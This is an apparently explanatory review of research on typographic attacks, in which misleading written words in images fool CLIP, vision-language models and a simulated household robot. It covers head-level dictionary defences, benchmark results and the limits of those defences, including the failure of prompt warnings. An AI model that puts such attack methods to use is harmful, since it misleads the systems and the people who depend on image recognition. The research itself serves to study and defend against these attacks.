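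CLIP's image encoder receives no prompt, and its heads may be more specialised. The small loss on clean images suggests that the chosen heads are not essential for recognising objects. But a head could carry information about objects that other heads also supply, in which case switching it off would have almost no effect. Even a Base-model head outputs 64 numbers, which is room for many features, and several heads can share the information about one word.

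A head that copies only writing and a head that copies only objects can add vectors in similar directions. A dictionary trained on the class token after the last layer might therefore learn a single "goose" feature that mixes the written word with the pictured bird, even if switching off the writing head stops the attack.

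## A separate dictionary for each attention head

In their later paper, Liu and colleagues tried to avoid such mixing by training dictionaries one step before the class token, where each head's output is still a separate vector. They wanted to find which heads carry written words and whether those heads differ from the ones that carry pictured objects.

They used the dictionaries only to choose heads. To defend CLIP, they then moved the chosen heads' attention from the patches to the class token, as Hufe and colleagues had done. They did not switch off any dictionary features in their experiments, so a successful defence is evidence that they chose useful heads, but only indirect evidence about the features.

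### One encoder per head and a shared decoder

In ViT-B/16, each of the 12 heads in a layer outputs 64 numbers. An ordinary transcoder would join these into one list of 768 numbers and learn features that can draw on any of them. Liu and colleagues instead give each head its own encoder matrix and let all the heads share one decoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big([\,W_1x_1;\;W_2x_2;\;\dots;\;W_hx_h\,] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

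Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the output of head *i*, and TopK keeps the 128 largest activations. The target *o* is the output of the whole attention block, after the final projection that mixes the heads' outputs. Training minimises the squared difference between *o* and *ô*.

Each head's dictionary has 16 features for every number the head outputs, which makes 1,024 features per head and 12,288 per layer in ViT-B/16. By construction, each feature's activation depends on only one head, so researchers can tell which head a feature belongs to without further analysis.

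The heads are still not entirely separate, however. Under the formula as written, they all share the 128 places, about 11 per head on average. If a word on the image activates many features in one head, these can push a second head's object features out of the top 128, even though the second head's output has hardly changed.

The researchers trained dictionaries for five CLIP models (ViT-B/16, L/14, H/14, g/14 and bigG/14), all of which OpenCLIP had trained on the public LAION-2B collection of captioned images. The dictionaries covered the last fifth of each model's layers, from two layers in ViT-B/16 to nine in ViT-bigG/14. The researchers trained them on ImageNet photographs without the labels.

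### Two scores for ranking heads

To tell reading heads from the others, Liu and colleagues scored every feature in two ways and averaged the scores over each head.

The Clarity Score comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which introduced it to measure how easily a person can grasp the common theme of a unit's example images. Dreyer and colleagues had used clarity in this sense when they examined the features of ViT-L/14. For a feature *c* with *N* top images, whose embeddings are *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e<sub>N</sub>*, it is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

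$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\langle e_i, e_j\rangle}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

The top images for a Siamese cat feature all look alike, so its score is high. The top images for a lettering feature might include a shampoo bottle, a book cover and a watermarked photograph. These have little in common apart from the writing, so the score is low. The researchers pick the heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below their layer's average. This requires neither labels nor images with added text. A low score can have other causes, such as abstract concepts and distracting backgrounds, according to the SemanticLens paper.

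The normalised Text Attribution Score does need added text. The researchers shrink each photograph by a fifth along one side and write a word in the freed strip, so they know which patches contain the writing. They then calculate the score as they did for random directions, but replace the random vector with the feature's encoder vector. If text patches contribute four times as much as ordinary patches on average, the score is 0.8. The researchers tuned the selection threshold for this score on a small set of attacked images.

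The two scores mostly agree. In all 29 late layers examined across the five models, heads with high attribution to text tended to have low clarity. Earlier layers showed no consistent relation. Among the features the paper shows, those with the highest attribution respond to product labels, book titles, watermarks and engraved plaques. One such feature in ViT-B/16 has an attribution of 0.92 and a clarity of 0.23, compared with 0.07 and 0.70 for an object feature in the same layer.

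### Accuracy with the chosen heads suppressed

The table gives object accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models.

| Defence | RTA-100 | 20-object photographs | PAINT photographs | IN-100-Text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
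| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Heads chosen by attribution score | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

Each score identified heads that matter to the attack. The largest gain, 46.9 points, came from the Clarity Score in ViT-H/14 on the 20-object photographs, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.0 point on average with the Clarity Score and by 0.4 with the attribution score. The loss of up to 1% reported in the abstract is an average, and ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score.

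The figures for the 20-object photographs are not quite comparable with one another. They correspond to whole numbers of images only if the researchers tested undefended CLIP and their own method on 160 photographs, and the two rival defences on 180. Their earlier paper on random directions also used 180, and there undefended CLIP got 19 or 20 more images right in every one of the five models. The 20 extra photographs are therefore probably the objects without a label, which are easy. Without them, Defense-Prefix would score about 64% instead of 67.8%, so the table understates the new method's lead. (The PAINT photographs show a smaller mismatch of the same kind, 110 images against 103.)

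The paper leaves out a comparison with random directions. The heads that Liu and colleagues had chosen using random directions gave slightly higher accuracy than the dictionary's attribution score on RTA-100 (71.7% against 70.8%) and IN-100-Text (77.0% against 76.7%). On the 20-object photographs, random directions would score about 76% after the same correction, about the same as the attribution score and below the Clarity Score's 82.4%. The trained features therefore did no better than random directions for computing attribution to text.

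The defence depended on which heads the researchers chose. For each model, they drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen using the Clarity Score, and suppressed each set in the same way. The table shows the change in accuracy on IN-100-Text, in percentage points.

| Model | Heads chosen by Clarity Score | Random heads, average | Random heads, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
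| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

This is a better control than Joseph and colleagues had for their 495 features. The chosen heads beat every random draw in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. The random draws also did much more harm to accuracy on clean images, which fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average. Still, some random sets recovered a good deal of accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that different sets of heads can protect CLIP about equally well.

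### Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large

The basic defence suppresses the chosen heads on every image, including those without writing. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that decides image by image. For head *i*, they measure the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token:

$$\varphi_i(x) = \Big\|\,W_O^{(i)}\sum_t A_t\,v_t(x)\Big\|$$

Here *A<sub>t</sub>* is the attention weight on token *t*, *v<sub>t</sub>* is what the head copies from it, and *W<sub>O</sub>* is the head's part of the output projection. The researchers record the mean *μ<sub>i</sub>* and standard deviation *σ<sub>i</sub>* of this length on clean photographs. On a new image, the program suppresses the head only if (*φ<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>i</sub>*)/*σ<sub>i</sub>* exceeds a threshold *θ*. This step does not use the dictionary and adds very little computation.

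With the Clarity Score, the average loss of accuracy on clean images shrank from 1.0 point to 0.2, and in ViT-bigG/14 from 3.3 points to 0.4. Protection against typographic attacks weakened, with accuracy falling from 69.9% to 67.7% on RTA-100 and from 82.4% to 76.8% on the 20-object photographs. With the attribution score, protection weakened less, and there was less clean accuracy to regain.

The researchers chose *θ* for each model from seven values between 0.25 and 3 by testing on half of the attacked images in IN-100-Text. The best value was 0.25 in four of the ten combinations of model and score. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 40% of clean photographs exceed that threshold, so the program would suppress each chosen head on a large share of ordinary images too. "Unusually large" is a loose description of such lengths, and the small loss of accuracy on clean images may be due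 as much to the model not needing those heads as to the program leaving them alone.

### The vision towers of Gemma, Qwen and InternVL

The larger vision-language models have their own image encoders, often called vision towers. Liu and colleagues trained new per-head dictionaries on the towers of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 and used these dictionaries to choose heads. They then set the output of those heads to zero, as in their earlier paper.

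The models were tested on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer correctly only if it ignores misleading text in the image. Each difficulty level has 3,166 questions. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Intervention | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none | 1,605 | 1,539 | 1,477 |
| | always on | 1,636 | 1,572 | 1,485 |
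| | only for large outputs | 1,653 | 1,577 | 1,495 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | none | 2,349 | 2,255 | 2,055 |
| | always on | 2,416 | 2,319 | 2,109 |
| | only for large outputs | 2,406 | 2,306 | 2,090 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | none | 2,022 | 1,924 | 1,586 |
| | always on | 2,019 | 1,925 | 1,584 |
| | only for large outputs | 2,023 | 1,923 | 1,586 |

Qwen's gains were about two percentage points and statistically reliable. Gemma's were smaller, and InternVL's results did not change. Accuracy on questions about clean images stayed almost the same for all three models.

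For Gemma, the researchers compared the always-on version with one random set of heads of equal size from the same layers. The random heads did as well on the easy and medium questions, but the chosen heads gave 28 more correct answers on the hard ones. The paper therefore does not claim that its method picks better heads in these models. It reports no such comparison for Qwen, where the gains were largest.

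The method can also fail, as it did in InternVL's deepest layer. When the researchers trained the dictionaries a second time, the heads they chose in that layer overlapped with the first choice by only 0.25, where 1 means the same set. They suggest that this tower may have no localised reading circuit. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, by contrast, three training runs ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlations of 0.989 or more). The ranking of whole heads in that model is therefore stable from run to run, but the individual features may not be, and Choi and colleagues found instability in the features.

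### Scrambled letters and blank borders

To check what the scores respond to, Liu and colleagues measured how much each head matters independently of the scores. They suppressed one head at a time and recorded how much object accuracy on attacked images rose. They then ranked the heads by this increase and compared the result with each score's ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

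They computed the attribution score with five different contents in the strip beside the photograph. The table gives the correlation between this score and the measured effect of each head.

| Content of the strip | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.622 | 0.385 |
| Patch of texture | 0.37 | 0.175 or less |
| Solid colour, or nothing | about 0.55 | 0.175 or less |

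Scoring the heads with scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking as scoring them with real words. The two rankings correlated at 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14, and the scrambled-letter scores predicted each head's effect slightly better. The score therefore detects heads that respond to lettering, whether or not the letters spell anything. In the terms of the paired test, a high score suggests that a head has text-form features or features for fragments of letters, but cannot show that it recognises words. The researchers draw the same conclusion.

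In ViT-B/16 the result is weaker still, because an empty strip ranked the heads nearly as well as real words. Many of the high-scoring heads seem to attend to image borders whether or not they contain writing. These heads may matter to the attack without specialising in writing, so the evidence doesn't justify calling them "lexical". In the larger ViT-H/14, strips without letters were of little use for ranking the heads, so the score does respond to lettering in that model.

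Tests with scrambled letters show what the attribution score detects in a head, but not that the head is insensitive to spelling. The score only records where the head's contribution comes from, and a head that responds to whole words also attends to scrambled ones, because it needs information from the letters to distinguish words from non-words.

### An ordinary dictionary of equal size

The best test of whether separate encoders help is to train an ordinary transcoder on the joined outputs of all the heads, with the same number of features, the same number active (128) and the same data. Liu and colleagues did this for ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, and assigned each feature of the joint dictionary to the head that contributed most to it. They also ranked the heads directly by their gradient attribution to text, without a dictionary. The last two columns show how many points object accuracy rose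 when they suppressed the chosen heads together, which they did for only some of the methods.

| How heads are ranked | Correlation, B/16 | Correlation, H/14 | Gain, B/16 | Gain, H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score, per-head dictionary | 0.569 | 0.350 | +12.5 | +15.3 |
| Attribution score, joint dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 | +14.4 | +17.6 |
| Gradient attribution, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 | not tested | not tested |
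| Clarity Score, per-head dictionary | 0.712 | 0.404 | +19.1 | +14.9 |
| Clarity Score, joint dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 | not tested | not tested |

The per-head design brought no advantage for the attribution score. The joint dictionary ranked heads equally well, and the heads it picked gave a larger gain in both models. The method without a dictionary ranked heads better than either dictionary design. The researchers say that for defence alone, the simpler selectors are as good.

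The per-head design did help the Clarity Score. Its correlation with head importance fell from 0.712 to 0.494 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.404 to 0.116 in ViT-H/14 when the score was computed on the joint dictionary. This matters because the Clarity Score is the only one of these methods that works without added text. The evidence for ViT-B/16 is weak, since its two late layers have only 24 heads and a correlation over 24 items is uncertain by about 0.2. The difference in ViT-H/14 is more convincing because that model has 96 late heads. Even with per-head dictionaries, the score ranks heads only roughly. At best it identified five of the six most important heads in ViT-B/16 and about half of the 24 most important in ViT-H/14.

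The table gives no Clarity Score for a head's own 64 output numbers or for random directions in a head. Either could be enough without a dictionary, given how well random directions worked for attribution. The table therefore shows that separate encoders beat a joint one for this purpose, but not that the heads' outputs need a dictionary.

Separate encoders also reconstruct the attention output somewhat less accurately. In ViT-B/16, the per-head dictionaries left 8.8% to 12.0% of its variance unexplained, depending on the layer, compared with 6.8% to 9.4% for the joint dictionaries. In ViT-H/14, the ranges were 13.6% to 25.8% for the per-head dictionaries and 10.7% to 21.4% for the joint ones. The per-head error is about 20% to 30% larger.

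That penalty may come from how CLIP itself represents features. In the joint dictionary, the head that contributed most to a feature typically accounted for only 10% to 14% of it, when an even spread would give 6% to 8%. Liu and colleagues treat this spread across heads as contamination that their design prevents. It could equally mean that CLIP represents many features using several heads, in which case forcing each feature into one head would split those features.

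*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an earlier study that trained dictionaries on attention outputs, joined the heads so that its dictionaries would not miss features that several heads produce together. Liu and colleagues cite that study as support for treating the heads as independent, but its stated reason for joining them suggests that they are not.

Other studies differ on how specialised heads are. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) examined the heads in the last four layers of an OpenCLIP model. For some heads, a single direction in the output captured nearly all of the head's role, while for others the role was spread over several directions. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compared the 12 heads of a vision transformer with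 random groupings of the same hidden units. Activity was only slightly more concentrated in the real heads, and the paper concludes that they are "minimally specialized". The two findings need not conflict, because a network with a few strongly specialised heads can still show little specialisation on average.

### A hundred words on 2,500 photographs

The most informative test for word features is in an appendix, where the researchers look for ways to make the Clarity Score fail. They took 2,500 photographs and either left them unchanged or added one of five things: the same word on every image, words from a set of five, words from a set of 100, scrambled letters, or a mark without letters. They then looked at which images most strongly activated the features that respond to text.

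With the set of 100 words, 69% of the text-responding features in layer 11 of ViT-B/16 had a single word on at least half of their top ten images. In the last six layers of ViT-H/14, the share was between 49% and 78%. If the words were spread evenly, each appeared on 25 images, and a feature that ignored which word was present would have the same word on five of its top ten images by chance only a few times in a million. Most of these features therefore depend on what the writing says, or at least on which letters it contains, and are not pure text-form features.

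This is the best evidence so far that dictionaries trained on CLIP contain something like word features. It is more striking because the dictionaries learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which writing is incidental. Another experiment in the appendix supports this. Detecting writing in each patch with one average "text" direction per head hardly worked (an area under the ROC curve of 0.37 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance), but using the directions of single features worked much better (0.74 to 0.92). The researchers attribute the failure to averaging over features that are selective for different words.

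With only 100 words in the set, however, a feature that detects a few letters can look like one that detects a whole word. If "rhinoceros" is the only word in the set that contains "rh", all the top images for a feature that detects those two letters will contain the written word "rhinoceros". One feature shown in the paper responds to images containing the text "Tamron" and "Tabor", which share several letters but no obvious meaning. Adding close misspellings or many more words to the set would distinguish letter features from word features.

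Individual heads may also specialize in different words. In an image of a boar labelled "cauliflower", the attribution map of one ViT-B/16 head covered the label, while another's covered only part of it. In an image of a melon labelled "pot", it was the other way round. These two examples only illustrate the idea.

### Why CLIP's own embeddings spoil the Clarity Score

The Clarity Score relies on the compared images having different words on them. When the researchers computed it on photographs with added words, it ranked the heads much less accurately. The table gives the correlation between the score's ranking and each head's measured effect. For the DINOv2 columns, they kept the same top images for each feature but compared them using embeddings from DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions.

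| Text on the scoring images | CLIP, B/16 | CLIP, H/14 | DINOv2, B/16 | DINOv2, H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.280 | 0.522 | 0.206 |
| One word on all images | 0.479 | 0.135 | 0.590 | 0.230 |
| Five words | 0.166 | 0.000 | 0.592 | 0.284 |
| A hundred words | 0.329 | 0.190 | 0.480 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.528 | 0.401 | 0.700 | 0.313 |
| Mark without letters | 0.610 | 0.251 | 0.555 | 0.177 |

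Suppose a feature's top images are a dog, a teapot and a bridge, each with the word "garden" on it. CLIP's embedding of an image moves towards a word written in it, so the three embeddings are close together and the feature gets a high Clarity Score. The score then misclassifies a feature that responds to writing as one that responds to a pictured object. Typographic attacks exploit the same effect. The researchers justified the score by saying that CLIP arranges images by their visual content rather than by the shapes of words, but this holds only when the words differ.

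Five words did more damage than one, probably because a single word on every image raises the similarity of all pairs alike, which partly preserves the order of the heads. With five words, the top ten images for a writing feature can all contain the same word, while those for an object feature contain a mixture, so similarity rises only for the writing features. The paper does not discuss this difference.

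Gjølbye and colleagues found that most networks trained only on images respond much less to which word is written. DINOv2 does not place the dog, the teapot and the bridge close together because they share a word, so the score stays low and the ranking holds up in every condition. The features' top images were informative, and the problem was only the space in which the researchers compared them. In ViT-H/14, however, the DINOv2 rankings were weak, at 0.18 to 0.31.

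The failure affects research more than the defence, because whoever sets up the defence can choose ordinary photographs as the scoring images. Dreyer and colleagues also used a relative of CLIP to compute their clarity measure, so a word feature in their dictionary could look clear for the wrong reason.

### No experiment on mixed features

The researchers argue in an appendix that a feature in a per-head dictionary tracks either the visual work of one head or the lexical work of another, "but never both". They assume that CLIP assigns reading and seeing to different heads, so a feature that can draw on only one head cannot combine them. No experiment in the paper tests this assumption. As context, they note that the outputs of different heads become less alike in the late layers, but two heads can have dissimilar outputs while each carries some information about both writing and pictured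 objects.

Separate encoders prevent a feature from adding up evidence from two heads, but a feature can still respond to two things within one head. If a CLIP head handled both words and pictured objects, like the heads that Feucht and colleagues found in larger models, its dictionary could learn a single "goose" feature for both the word and the bird.

Unlike the paired test, none of the paper's controls compares a written word with pictures of the thing it names, so none would reveal such a feature. The feature panels show only the top images of features with extreme attribution scores, whereas a mixed feature would tend to have an intermediate score, because its support would come from the writing on some images and from the object on others.

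The Clarity Score would also miss this mixture, because CLIP places the written word near pictures of the thing, so the top images of a mixed "goose" feature could look like a tight cluster. Liu and colleagues did not use the separate measure that *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* defines for units with several meanings. It sorts a unit's example images into two groups and calculates how far apart the groups are. In DINOv2's space, it might detect a feature whose top images split into images of the word "goose" and pictures of geese.

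As a first check with existing materials, a researcher could take each feature that concentrated on one of the 100 words and look up its top images among ordinary photographs without added text. Pictures of the thing the word names would suggest a mixed feature, and unrelated objects with writing on them would suggest a word feature.

Even if every feature responded to only one of the two, the shared decoder could still give similar directions to one head's feature for the written word and another head's feature for pictured geese. The paper does not report the cosine similarity of such pairs, which could be calculated from the trained dictionaries.

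## How strong the attack is in recent models, and what is lost when reading is removed

Until 2025, RTA-100 was the largest set of photographs with real misleading labels. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) assembled a more varied set and used it to compare 99 models that, like CLIP, match images with captions.

### Sticky notes beside 660 kinds of object

Nine people took 1,162 photographs with their own phones, indoors and outdoors. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words, some of which matter in traffic, such as "pedestrian". Each photograph also has two edited copies, one with the word painted over in the colour of the note and one with the same word in a printed font. The scene is the same in all three versions, so differences in a model's accuracy between them come from the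 writing.

Each model chose between two answers, the object's name and the word on the note. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a score well below 50% means the model usually chooses the word.

Handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, and printed words by about 36. Among models that scored above 90% with the word hidden, handwriting and print had the same outcome on about 85% of the photographs. On most of the others, only the printed word fooled the model (an average of 154 photographs, compared with 18 where only the handwriting did). Printed words are therefore a good guide to which photographs are vulnerable, as Westerhoff and colleagues conclude, but testing only with print would overestimate how often a handwritten note succeeds against models like CLIP.

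The table gives the accuracy of some of these models in percent.

| Model | Training images | Word hidden | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI's | 98.2 | 32.9 | 26.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 96.5 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 97.6 | 39.7 | 20.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, large | 98.0 | 88.7 | 81.7 |
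| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, large, filtered with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 98.5 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | CommonPool, small | 74.7 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

OpenAI's original models did much worse than the rest. RN50x4, in which Goh and colleagues found the Spider-Man neuron, chose the handwritten word on two thirds of the photographs.

### Why some models resist

The OpenCLIP team had trained the same ViT-B/16 design on ten collections of captioned images, and accuracy on the handwritten notes varied widely with the collection, from 68% to 92%. One collection, CommonPool, has both filtered and unfiltered versions. The model trained on only the pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated as similar scored about 18 points lower on the notes than the model trained on the unfiltered version. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes ViT-L/14's weakness on to the new model. A likely reason is that ViT-L/14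 gives a high score to an image with its own caption written on it, so the filter keeps many such images.

Some models are robust probably because they never learned to read well. The handwritten notes barely lowered the scores of thirteen ViT-B/32 models trained on small or medium-sized collections, but these models scored only 73% to 91% even with the word hidden. The other 86 models lost about 30 points on average. Within the DataComp family of collections, training on more images also increased vulnerability. A ViT-B/16 scored 80.1% on the handwritten notes after training on the large version and 68.4% after training on the extra-large one.

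The design of the network matters too. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 did 21 points worse than its ViT-B/32, perhaps because smaller patches preserve small letters better. SigLIP, which uses a different training loss, averaged 75.8% against 69.0% for comparable CLIP models, but this compares only two models of each kind. Ilharco and colleagues had found larger models more vulnerable, but Westerhoff and colleagues saw no clear link between the number of parameters and the loss of accuracy across the 99 models. Accuracy clearly fell as the note took up more of the picture.

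### Larger models with a similar encoder

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested twelve larger vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. The LLaVA models among them all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution. On its own, that encoder scored 33.9% on the handwritten notes. LLaVA scored 58.4% with a language model of 7 billion parameters and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The encoder's output must therefore still contain a good deal of information about the pictured object, even when CLIP's comparison with captions gives the wrong answer.

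A version of LLaVA trained with a more robust encoder did no better on the photographs than the original, even though the notes lowered that encoder's score by 25 points instead of 65.

Commercial models lost less accuracy. GPT-4o scored 96.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 91.1% and GPT-4o mini 84.7%. In August 2026, *QuISE* added scores for four more models and for attacks with more carefully chosen words. In the SELF set, a vision-language model picked the misleading text to suit the image. All figures are accuracy under attack, so some of the errors might have occurred without the attack.

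| Model | Handwritten notes (SCAM) | Text that fits the scene (SceneTAP) | Text chosen by a model (SELF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

An unrelated word on a sticky note is now a weak attack on some of these models, but misleading text in general is still effective. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026.

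*QuISE* also tested whether the attack depends on the text's appearance or its content, using 600 attacked images and two of the models. Changing the appearance, for example by blurring the text or changing its font, raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%. Changing or removing the content raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images. Some of these content changes deleted the text altogether, so the second average does not isolate the effect of meaning, but it does show that these models respond to more than the presence of lettering.

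Warning a model about typographic attacks is an unreliable defence. When Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, the models remained about as vulnerable as before. Teker and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL 7B colour words written in ink of a different colour and asked for the ink colour. The model was right 31.1% of the time when told to ignore the written word, and 60.0% of the time when asked a shorter question that did not mention the word. With nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

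### A robot that picks up the wrong thing

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied what happens when a misread label leads to a physical action. They used a simulated household robot that has to find an object by name, pick it up and carry it elsewhere in the home. In each trial, they added a label to the scene with the requested object's name printed on it.

The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials, or 67.8%. In 37 of these it took the label, and in the other three it took a knife that stood in front of the label. It delivered the wrong thing in seven of the 40 trials. In the other 33, it carried the wrong thing to the destination but failed to put it down, which also happened with the right object when there was no label.

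One mistake was enough to mislead the robot because it stores what it recognises on a map of the home. In several trials, it misclassified the label early on, explored for several seconds, then came back and picked it up without checking it again.

The failure rate depends on choices that make the result less general. The standard software for this robot recognises objects with a detector that written labels do not fool. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to decide which detected object was the requested one, to imitate other robots that rely on CLIP. They also confirmed that labels could mislead one such system, which only navigates. Of 1,199 trials, they kept the 59 in which the robot, without a label, had at least carried an object to the destination. If these are typical of what a capable robot would face, the failure rate could plausibly be between 55% and 78%. The study also has no control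 with a blank label or an unrelated word, so it is unclear how often the robot picks up a label for reasons other than what is written on it.

Iranmanesh and Liu propose that a robot confirm an object from several viewpoints before storing it and check it again just before grasping, but they did not test these measures. Neither measure would stop CLIP from reading, which a household robot needs to do to tell a jar of salt from a jar of sugar.

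### What object accuracy leaves out

Many questions about images can only be answered by reading, such as what speed limit a road sign shows, what brand a bottle is or what dose is printed on a packet of medicine. A defence that suppresses all writing makes these questions harder to answer, but the usual tests of defences don't include them.

The omission is clearest in the formal goal that Liu and colleagues set for their defence based on random directions. They look for the smallest set of network components whose suppression satisfies two conditions. In simplified notation, these are

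$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x_{\text{text}}),\,y)\big] < \epsilon_{\text{robust}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x),\,y)\big] < \epsilon_{\text{benign}}$$

*F* is the classifier after the intervention, *x* is a photograph, *x*<sub>text</sub> is the same photograph with a distracting word, *y* is the pictured class, and 𝓛 is the classification error. The conditions correspond to object accuracy and clean accuracy. Both measures count only the pictured class as correct, so a model that could no longer read might still meet the conditions.

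### Reading and ignoring in the same photograph

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built RIO-Bench in *Read or Ignore?* to measure object recognition and reading on the same photographs. Its test set has 3,166 photographs that contain writing, each with a question about an object and a question about the writing. For a photograph with a bottle of Bowmore, a Scotch whisky, the answer to the object question is "bottle" and the answer to the text question is the brand.

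A model answers each question on the original photograph and again after the researchers add misleading text. For object questions, the text names an object not in the picture. For text questions, it contradicts the right answer but does not cover the writing the model needs to read. A model will therefore fail the attacked object questions if it relies on all writing, and the text questions if it ignores all writing.

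Waseda and colleagues tested six models, then trained each one further in two ways, with 16,000 examples each time. The "ignore" training used only questions about objects, while the "mixed" training used equal numbers of questions about objects and text. Both used images with misleading text. In the table, object scores are percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions with misleading text, averaged over three levels of difficulty. Text scores are percent agreement with people's answers on the original photographs.

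| Model | Object, before | Object, ignore | Object, mixed | Text, before | Text, ignore | Text, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 49.5 | 30.3 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.3 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 54.5 | 15.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.9 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 59.2 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 81.3 |
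| SmolVLM 2B | 51.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 72.3 | 35.4 | 68.9 |

Before training, none of the models did well on both the object questions and the reading questions. The ignore training nearly solved the object questions but lowered every model's text score, by between 4 and 39 points. The mixed training gave almost the same object accuracy with little or no loss in reading. It also helped models read the right text when a misleading phrase was present, and Qwen2.5-VL's score on those questions rose from 78.1% to 85.3%.

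A model can therefore learn to resist misleading text and still read. But the models may have learned a narrower skill. After mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.0% on clean object questions and 99.2% on the attacked questions meant to be hardest, although misleading text should not make a question easier. The added word always names a wrong option, so a model that reads it can rule that option out. In the hardest questions, the word names the wrong option most similar to the right answer, which is the most helpful one to rule out. A model that relied on this trick would reject the right answer when a label is true. Similarly, the misleading phrases in the text questions are always white with a black outline, and a model could learn to distrust that style. Testing the models on handwritten notes and truthful labels would show whether they rely on either shortcut.

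### Where the decision to read can happen

CLIP's image encoder receives only the image, so it produces the same embedding whether the user wants to identify the object or read the word. A defence that removes the word inside the encoder therefore removes it for both tasks. This is also true of the version of the per-head defence that suppresses heads only when their output is unusually large, because that output depends on the image and not on the task. Defense-Prefix changes only the captions, so the user could leave out the prefix when the task is to read.

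Waseda and colleagues tested which part of a model learns to read selectively. Training only the language model of LLaVA-1.5 7B worked almost as well as training the whole model. Training only the image encoder raised accuracy on attacked object questions by about 10 points, but lowered the text score from 49.5% to 41.7%. They conclude that selective reading depends mainly on the language model, and that defences in the image encoder are poorly suited to models that have to read. The result for Qwen2.5-VL adds little support, because training only its encoder left its text scores unchanged to one decimal place, which suggests that the training hardly changed how the model reads.

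*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that represents either the picture or the writing, depending on a text prompt. Stickers with wrong class names reduced the accuracy of ordinary models on ImageNet to 48.31%, and telling this encoder to ignore the text made it more robust. This approach keeps both kinds of information available but requires training a new encoder.

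### Defences that have faced a reading test

The defence in *QuISE* shows that tests on clean object photographs can miss a loss in reading. It changes only the image. A program makes two different versions, replacing any writing that might affect the answer with irrelevant words, and accepts a new answer only if the model gives the same one for both. On three sets of clean object photographs, with three models and 9,006 answers in all, the defence never turned a right answer into a wrong one. On questions that require reading, however, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score. Deleting the writing instead protected the models slightly better against attacks, but the share of the reading score they kept was 37 to 42 percentage points lower.

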